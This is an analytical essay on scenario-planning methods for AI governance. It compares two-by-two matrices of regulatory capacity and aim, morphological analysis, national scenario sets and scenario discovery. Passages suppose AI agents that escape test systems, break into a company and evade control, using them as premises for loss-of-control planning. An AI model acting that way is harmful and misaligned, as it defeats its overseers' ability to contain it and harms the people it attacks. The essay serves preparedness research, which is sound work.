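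Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) criticise two-by-twos more generally in *N-Factorial Scenarios*. They argue that the two ends of an axis should be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility, and that most scenario axes fail this test. One matrix they criticise has an axis running from laissez-faire policy to active "system-building" by the state. It omits a socialist command economy, which is further along the same line. They propose turning each end into its own yes-or-no question. Two axes then produce four questions and up to 16 combinations of answers, of which the usual matrix shows only four.

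"Misaimed" has a similar problem because it covers both off-target and counterproductive regimes. An analyst following Roth and colleagues would ask separately whether any enforced rule reduces the danger and whether any increases it. The answer to both is yes for a regulator that makes developers test their isolation software and also publish the flaws they haven't repaired. Sixteen stories would be too many for most workshops, but asking the two questions takes a few minutes and makes the four stories more accurate.

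### Could planners delete the most useful cell?

If capable regimes usually aim well, the two axes are correlated and strong but misaimed regimes will be rare. The usual procedure for building a two-by-two handles this badly. According to a textbook by Wright and Cairns, quoted by Roth and colleagues, a team that finds one of the four combinations implausible should conclude that the two factors are not independent, combine them into one, and choose another factor for the second axis.

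Applied to capacity and aim, this advice could bring back the single scale that the matrix was meant to replace. If officials found it hard to imagine a powerful regulator working on the wrong problem, they would strike out that cell, merge the two axes into one from weak to strong, and use the free axis for something else, such as economic growth. The finished set of scenarios would not show that aim had been considered.

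A team should therefore look for examples before it deletes the cell. Take-Off and the US National Project both contain powerful regimes whose aims are poorly suited to preventing loss of control. Both scenarios are fictional, but their builders found them plausible. The textbook rule is also too strict, because all four combinations can be possible, though not equally probable, even when the two factors are strongly correlated.

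### Where did AI capability go?

Both axes describe the regulator, so the matrix leaves out what AI systems can do. In the worked event, the agent can break into one company, and the developer can still shut it down. A much less capable agent would never leave the test system, and none of the four regulators would have anything to respond to. If the agent were much more capable, the damage might spread before the strong and well-aimed regulator read its one-day report. After the July break-in, OpenAI wrote that safeguards need to operate "at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and few inspectors can work that fast.

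Leaving out an axis for AI capability is a serious drawback, because on many questions about AI, capability would rank above both governance capacity and governance aim in impact and uncertainty. A planner who replaces a capability axis with an aim axis may end up with less useful scenarios.

The matrix works better as an addition to an existing scenario set. The planner picks one scenario, keeps its technology and economy fixed, and writes four versions of the regulator, one for each cell. Transformation Economy suits this because GO-Science says the US government has influence over the leading AI companies but doesn't say what it uses that influence for. A health department could test its policy options against all four regulators in an afternoon, then repeat the exercise in Slow Burn to see whether the same policy still looks best.

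### How people use the axes

Planners may also disagree about what the axes are for. The axes are meant to help people with different views of the future work within one structure. In *Practicing the scenario axes technique*, van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) closely observed professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. They found three uses of the axes side by side, which they call "backbone", "building scaffold" and "foundation", and the axes did not bring the different views together. Because they studied only one institute, their findings show that such confusion can happen among professionals but not how common it is.

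In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) also find that interpretations vary significantly, even among planners of the same school, and doubt that the method is as easy as it looks.

In a workshop on AI regulators, one participant might use the matrix to compare the EU and California, which requires evidence about real agencies. Another might use it to imagine four stories, then forget the axes once the stories are written. These participants will hinder each other, but the organiser can prevent some of this by saying at the start which task the group is doing.

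Schultz, Crews and Lum add that the method can create a "flatland" of futures in which nobody has examined the worldviews behind the stories. An aim axis helps a little because it makes participants ask what the rules are for. But if all the participants fear the same danger, they will choose it as the reference danger and may never discuss whether it was the right choice.

### What must a government be able to do?

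The matrix can show that a regulator needs more capacity without showing what the regulator should be able to do with it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, an August 2026 proposal, offers a method for identifying those abilities, which defence and emergency planners already use. They imagine a range of crises and list what the government must be able to do in them.

For AI, the proposal starts with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. Within each class, the researchers choose three either-or axes and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. The axes for cyberattack are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts by itself or waits for human approval.

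They then list capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment" for cutting off an AI system that is already in use. Raters go through the scenarios and answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability:

1. Does the scenario create a need for it?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?

They also score it from 1 to 3 for effectiveness, and separately for the harm that using it would do. Finally, the government chooses a decision rule. It might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or only those that the worst cases require.

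In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treat the results as illustrations. Coordination measures, such as mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most decision rules. When only decisive measures counted, containing deployed systems came first. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the researchers warn that a government with only part of the set "may effectively hold nothing". If that is right, a regulator could move far along the capacity axis before it protected anyone from an escaped agent.

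The proposal ties capacity to a named danger, at least when it sets out what governments need. Raters judge each capability against particular scenarios, so a government can see that one power matters for biological attacks and another for loss of control, which an all-purpose governance score can't show. The list of capabilities therefore depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that US emergency planners once used were about terrorism, and the paper says this skewed their list. A government could have acquired everything on it and still been badly prepared for other disasters.

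But the proposal measures only the capacity governments need. It leaves an audit of the capacity each government has for later work, so a planner can't yet use the proposal to place a country on the capacity axis.

It also assumes that the government will use its capabilities well. To decide when a capability comes into play, raters ask when "a good-faith government" would know that it should use the capability and agree to do so. Raters need a common assumption, or they would be judging different governments, but this one keeps the whole exercise in the top row of the matrix. A power to cut off a developer's computers gets the same rating whether it belongs to the testing agency or the labelling agency. The assumption is most awkward for concentration of power, because there the government itself may be the danger. The harm score helps somewhat, since a cautious government can rule out capabilities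 that endanger other people, but raters assume that the user means well when they give that score.

Planners could correct for this by also asking, for each capability on the list, whether any agency has it and whether using it in this scenario is that agency's job. In the invented break-in, the vital capability is halting the developer's tests. The strong but misaimed regulator can halt them, but doing so is no agency's job. The proposal partly addresses the second question, because it recommends naming a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis. According to the proposal, no UK body has been named to work out which AI capabilities the government needs across its departments.

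## When are more than two axes worth the trouble?

A two-by-two of capacity and aim leaves out what AI systems can do, who owns them, and whether governments cooperate. A planner who wants to vary those too needs more axes, and each new axis with two outcomes doubles the number of possible scenarios. In morphological analysis, planners keep the number manageable by checking outcomes in pairs and dropping every scenario that contains a pair they find incoherent.

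### How the UK team got from 32 stories to five

In 2023 the Government Office for Science listed 27 uncertainties about AI, from chip shortages to public sentiment, and grouped them into the five two-ended axes that produce its 32 combinations.

The team then tested each outcome against every outcome on the other axes. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, which makes 40 tests. That is more than the 32 combinations of all five axes, so the method saves little work at this size, though two outcomes are easier to judge at a time than five. It saves more work with more axes. Nine axes have 512 combinations but need only 144 tests.

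Each failed test removes a quarter of the combinations. If the team had decided that open access could not coexist with safe AI, it would have cut eight of the 32. In its account of the method, the Government Office for Science does not say which 19 combinations it cut before sending the remaining 13 to the experts.

It admits that two-ended axes are an "unrealistically binary simplification", which it used only to narrow the field. Once it had five stories, it restored the detail by scoring each from 1 to 5 on every axis.

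### A precedent for splitting an axis

For the 2026 set, GO-Science used six factors, again scored from 1 to 5. These scores can combine in 15,625 ways, and the set contains five stories, so most of the work was choosing which combinations to use.

The sixth factor is labour displacement, which was part of the use axis in 2023. Giving it a separate axis helps distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy, where businesses also adopt AI widely but workers fare much worse.

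Besides separating two factors that can vary independently, GO-Science grouped two that tend to move together. It moved shortages of chips and data from the axis for ownership and access to the capability axis, because they correlate more directly with capability.

Neither UK set does the same for capacity and aim. The closest axes are cooperation and safety (called security in the 2026 set).

| Axis | Low end | High end |
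|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, 2023 | Countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions; conflict and supply disruption are greater | Countries share resources and align their regulations; conflict and disruption are lower |
| Cooperation, 2026 | Rivalry over powerful, militarised AI causes fragmentation and conflict and disrupts supply chains | Rivalry continues, but nations agree on shared governance standards and supply chains are fairly stable |
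| Safety, 2023 | Safety work lags behind AI progress, and some critical systems use AI because it is useful, safe or not | Safety work keeps pace, and critical systems use AI only where people have confidence in the safeguards |
| Security, 2026 | AI often evades control, nobody can fully explain its reasoning, and severe misuse is widespread | AI acts as intended, people can understand its reasoning, and misuse is rarer and less severe |

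Neither cooperation axis specifies whether anyone enforces the common rules or what the rules are for. Both also tie regulation to supply chains and conflict, so neither has an obvious place for a world where governments agree on AI rules while a war cuts off chip supplies. The safety and security axes describe results rather than rules.

### What would a governance axis have cost?

Suppose the 2023 team had added governance to its five axes. The number of extra stories depends on how it did so.

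| What the team adds | Governance outcomes | Combinations | Pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 32 | 40 |
| One strength axis | Weak; strong | 64 | 60 |
| Separate axes for capacity and aim | All four cells of the two-by-two | 128 | 84 |
| One factor with the weak cells merged | Weak; strong and well aimed; strong and misaimed | 96 | 70 |

The last row works because aim makes little difference to a regime that can enforce almost nothing. In the earlier formula, protection is capacity times aim. If capacity is 0.1, moving aim from −0.5 to 0.5 raises protection from −0.05 to 0.05. If capacity is 0.8, the same move raises it from −0.4 to 0.4. Merging the two weak regimes therefore loses only the small difference. This approach needs 50% more combinations than a plain strength axis, but it includes the capable but misaimed regime.

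Merging the two weak-agency cells is a mistake if the scenario runs long enough for the agency to grow. A weak agency that checks chatbot labels and a weak agency that tests for cyber capability provide about equally little protection this year, but they will be very different agencies once each has 300 staff. A planner whose scenario ends far in the future should keep all four cells, or at least write down what the weak agency is trying to do.

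### A consistency check, with and without aim

The experts consulted by the Government Office for Science thought that higher global cooperation fitted best with safer AI, since it makes coherent global regulation more likely, "resulting in improved safety". A tester who accepted this might rule out the pair "higher global cooperation" and "less safe", which would remove a quarter of all the combinations.

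The experts' reason holds only if the common rules address the danger, which chatbot labels would not. Of the 96 combinations, 24 pair higher cooperation with less safe AI, eight for each kind of regime. The experts' reason counts against the eight with a strong, well-aimed regime, but it gives no grounds for removing the eight with a strong but misaimed regime and little for removing the eight with a weak one. A tester who looked only at cooperation and safety would have removed all 24, so the tester has to consider the kind of regime together with those two outcomes.

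The UK team evidently treated the experts' pairings as tendencies, because its final stories depart from several of them. AI Disrupts the Workforce has the highest possible score for safety and the lowest for cooperation. Unpredictable Advanced AI has top scores for both capability and open access, although the experts thought open access fitted best with lower capability. This approach seems right, because an unlikely pair may be just the kind of case to include in a stress test. A team should drop a pair only if none of its members can write a believable story that contains it.

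The same caution applies to the pair "high capacity" and "misaimed". If capacity and aim are separate axes, a team that believed strong regulators always aim well would delete 32 of 128 stories on that assumption alone.

### Schiff's five dimensions of governance

A planner could also divide governance more finely. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, describes five dimensions, each with two poles:

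- centralised or decentralised institutions
- robust or minimal monitoring and enforcement
- adaptive or enduring rules
- private leadership or shared control
- a broad or targeted range of social concerns

Giving each of the five a two-ended axis would produce 32 kinds of regime, without yet covering technology. Crossing those with the UK's five axes would produce 1,024 scenarios.

Enforcement is the closest of the five to capacity. It covers testing before release, monitoring afterwards, independent audits, incident reports, and the penalties or incentives that make companies take them seriously. Schiff thinks good enforcement makes regulation more effective, but he warns that it is expensive and can slow innovation, "in the worst case without actually achieving the desired protections". A regime that failed in this way could be capable but misaimed, or it could have the right aim but a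 poor design.

He also warns that the dimensions are "highly entangled", so some combinations are more feasible than others. His four examples from other fields suggest that enforcement tends to be stronger where the scope is narrower. International aviation has the most robust enforcement and a narrow scope, mainly safety. Climate agreements combine a focus on emissions with wider social aims, and their enforcement is minimal. Organic food labels cover animal welfare, health and the environment, and private auditors check them inconsistently, sometimes at the request of the companies they audit. Open-source software communities have broad social goals and no formal enforcement. Four cases can't establish a rule, but Schiff offers a reason to expect one, which is that inspectors can check clear and limited objectives more easily.

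Breadth can't stand in for aim, because widening a regime's scope can improve its aim or dilute it, depending on where it started. A regime that covers more dangers is more likely to cover the one that matters, but it may have fewer people working on it. The two invented agencies are equally narrow, and only the testing agency is on target for severe cyberattack. A third agency that split its 300 staff evenly among ten dangers, including cyberattack, would have 30 people on the problem, which is far better than the labelling agency and far worse than the testing agency. Narrow scope can also be well or badly aimed depending on the reader's concern. Aviation's narrow scope suits someone worried about crashes but fails someone worried about emissions.

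Schiff's forecast suggests how a regime could become misaimed when its scope and enforcement are entangled. He expects regulators to concentrate on problems with measurable targets, such as bias, privacy and some kinds of safety, while harder social problems are left to looser efforts at advocacy and reform. If the reference danger is one of those harder problems, such as growing inequality, even strict, well-funded AI inspections could give people little protection from it.

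### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used more factors than the UK team. It started with 25 and kept nine, choosing ones that would change major decisions and were as causally independent as possible. It dropped public backlash, for example, because it expected this to matter mainly through its effect on other factors, such as the chance of a treaty. Each of the nine was a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations of answers.

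CFG reduced 512 possible worlds to about ten typical stories. Instead of judging each world separately, it examined pairs and triplets of answers, discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. In one test it ruled out an escalating US–China race for a decisive advantage in worlds where AI cannot speed up its own development, arguing that governments would not give AI that much priority without such rapid gains. Someone who thinks governments would race for much smaller gains could reasonably keep those worlds.

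CFG made another decision similar to the merger of the weak regimes. It judged that a reliable method for aligning very advanced AI matters less if AI never learns to automate its own research, because the systems are then less likely to become highly capable. It therefore combined the aligned and unaligned versions of scenarios without such automation, which reduced 512 combinations to 384.

On governance, though, CFG combines the question of whether an agreement has legal force with the question of what it is for. Its parameter for a multilateral safety agreement is a "yes" only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold. A "no" could mean that there is no agreement, that an agreement is voluntary, or that all the major powers have signed a strict, binding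 treaty on chatbot labels. CFG had good reason not to add a tenth parameter to its nine, but it could have allowed three answers to this one instead of two.

More parameters also create more chances for error. CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in its list, but describes the same parameter as a lead of at least a year when explaining one of its consistency tests. A team working with two axes would probably notice such a contradiction, because everyone can see the whole grid.

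### When the combinations run into the millions

Convergence Analysis calls such factors "strategic parameters", a term borrowed from the researcher Matthijs Maas. They are features of the world that largely determine which ways of governing advanced AI are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial. Common examples are how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align. Aim meets this definition because it determines whether giving a regulator more inspectors is beneficial.

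Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through the combinations by hand at about four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take. In one study it reviews, Hua and Belfield examine how well EU competition law would work in different AI futures. Their parameters have 486 combinations, so they mostly assess the parameters one at a time. Convergence Analysis points out that this can miss how parameters change each other's effects. For example, people might prefer advanced AI to arrive late if alignment is hard and early if it is easy. Similarly, whether more governance capacity is better depends on the aim.

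In another study in the review, Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, which give 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about the parameters and used software to find four scenarios that captured clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis notes that such scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can.

Even a model this large can merge capacity with aim. In *AI Alternative Futures*, Kyle Kilian's survey sheet for a model of this kind, the options for international governance are "weak", "capable" and "good". Weak means that collective action declines, capable means a modest increase in norms and safety agreements, and good means widespread norms, an international safety regime and stronger institutions. These options form a single scale of strength, but the strongest is labelled "good". Experts must also say how each outcome would affect security, and that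 label makes it hard to answer that strong governance would reduce it.

Fixing this would not add any combinations. The sheet gives international governance three values, and the modeller could replace these with "weak", "strong and well aimed" and "strong and misaimed". This would remove the midpoint of the strength scale but add a regime that the present scale cannot represent.

Some software also models how outcomes influence one another. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of global crises with 11 factors and 45 possible states. Team members judged how strongly each state would promote or inhibit states of the other factors, which can take up to 1,840 judgements. A program then used these judgements to generate the model's predictions.

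A zero in the Cascade Institute's matrix can mean that one state barely affects another, that opposite influences cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to say. The difference matters when scoring the influence of capacity on aim. A modeller who entered zero because nobody has tested whether capable regimes aim well would get the same output as one who had strong evidence that they aim no better than others. Anyone who uses such a matrix for governance should record separately which zeros mean "unknown".

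### Searching for the cases where a policy fails

All these methods describe futures first and test policies afterwards. Scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert set out in 2010, instead starts with a policy and a computer model of the system it is supposed to affect. Analysts run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and mark the runs in which the policy fails. They then use a statistical search to find a simple description of those runs, such as "fuel prices are low and demand grows quickly", and use that description as the scenario.

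A good description has high coverage, meaning that it includes most of the failures, and high density, meaning that most of the runs it includes are failures. It should also mention only a few inputs, so that people can use it. So the analyst can start with dozens of uncertainties and use the search to find the two or three that should be axes.

The formula for protection can serve as a toy model. Suppose the hospital group's plan fails whenever the national agency provides protection of less than 0.25. A computer generates thousands of agencies, with capacity spread evenly from 0 to 1 and aim spread evenly from −1 to 1. The plan fails in about 80 percent of the runs. It fails in every run where aim is below 0.25, and these runs account for 78 percent of the failures. It also fails in every run where capacity is below 0.25, but those runs account for only 31 percent of the failures, so an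 analyst would make aim the first axis.

If aim ranges only from 0.5 to 1, meaning that every agency is at least fairly well aimed, the plan fails in about 35 percent of the runs, and capacity is below 0.25 in 72 percent of those failures. In this case a single strength scale would identify most of the failures. Whether aim deserves its own axis therefore depends on how much it could plausibly vary, and the analyst chooses that range as an input to the runs.

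The main difficulty with using scenario discovery for AI governance is that it needs a good simulation model. Engineers can simulate a reservoir or a power grid well enough to learn something from ten thousand runs, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI regulator affects the chance of a severe cyberattack. The toy model just multiplies two numbers, so running it only shows the consequences of that assumption. Morphological analysis doesn't need a simulation, because people can judge whether two outcomes are compatible without calculating what follows from them. But it doesn't show which combinations would make a particular policy fail.

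### How many axes to use

A planner can decide whether an axis is worth adding by writing down the best choice in each story. For example, the hospital group might cross AI capability with the three kinds of agency.

| | Weak agency | Strong and well-aimed agency | Strong but misaimed agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is a modest help to attackers** | Basic defences | Basic defences | Basic defences |
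| **AI is a great help to attackers** | Expensive defences | Basic defences, plus the agency's warnings | Expensive defences |

Capability is worth including because it changes the choice in two of the three columns, and aim is too because the right choice in the bottom row differs between the two strong agencies. If the group had already decided to buy the expensive defences whatever happened, neither axis would affect that decision and the group could skip the exercise.

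The answer also depends on who is planning. The hospital group makes the same choices under a weak agency as under a strong but misaimed one, so it could merge those columns if it remembers that the misaimed agency will appear to outsiders to offer protection. Legislators need to keep the columns separate because the weak agency needs more power, while the misaimed one needs a new task.

Planners should start with two axes and add another only if it can change while the others stay fixed, and if changing it would alter their choice in at least one story. Most teams should stop at about six axes, where reasoning by hand becomes unworkable, and use software beyond that only if they have time to make the judgements it requires. Scenario discovery is worth the effort when a credible simulation already exists. For a team redesigning one regulator, capacity and aim are enough. A team writing a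 national scenario set should keep its axes for technology and world politics and add governance as one factor with three values: weak, strong and well aimed, or strong but misaimed.
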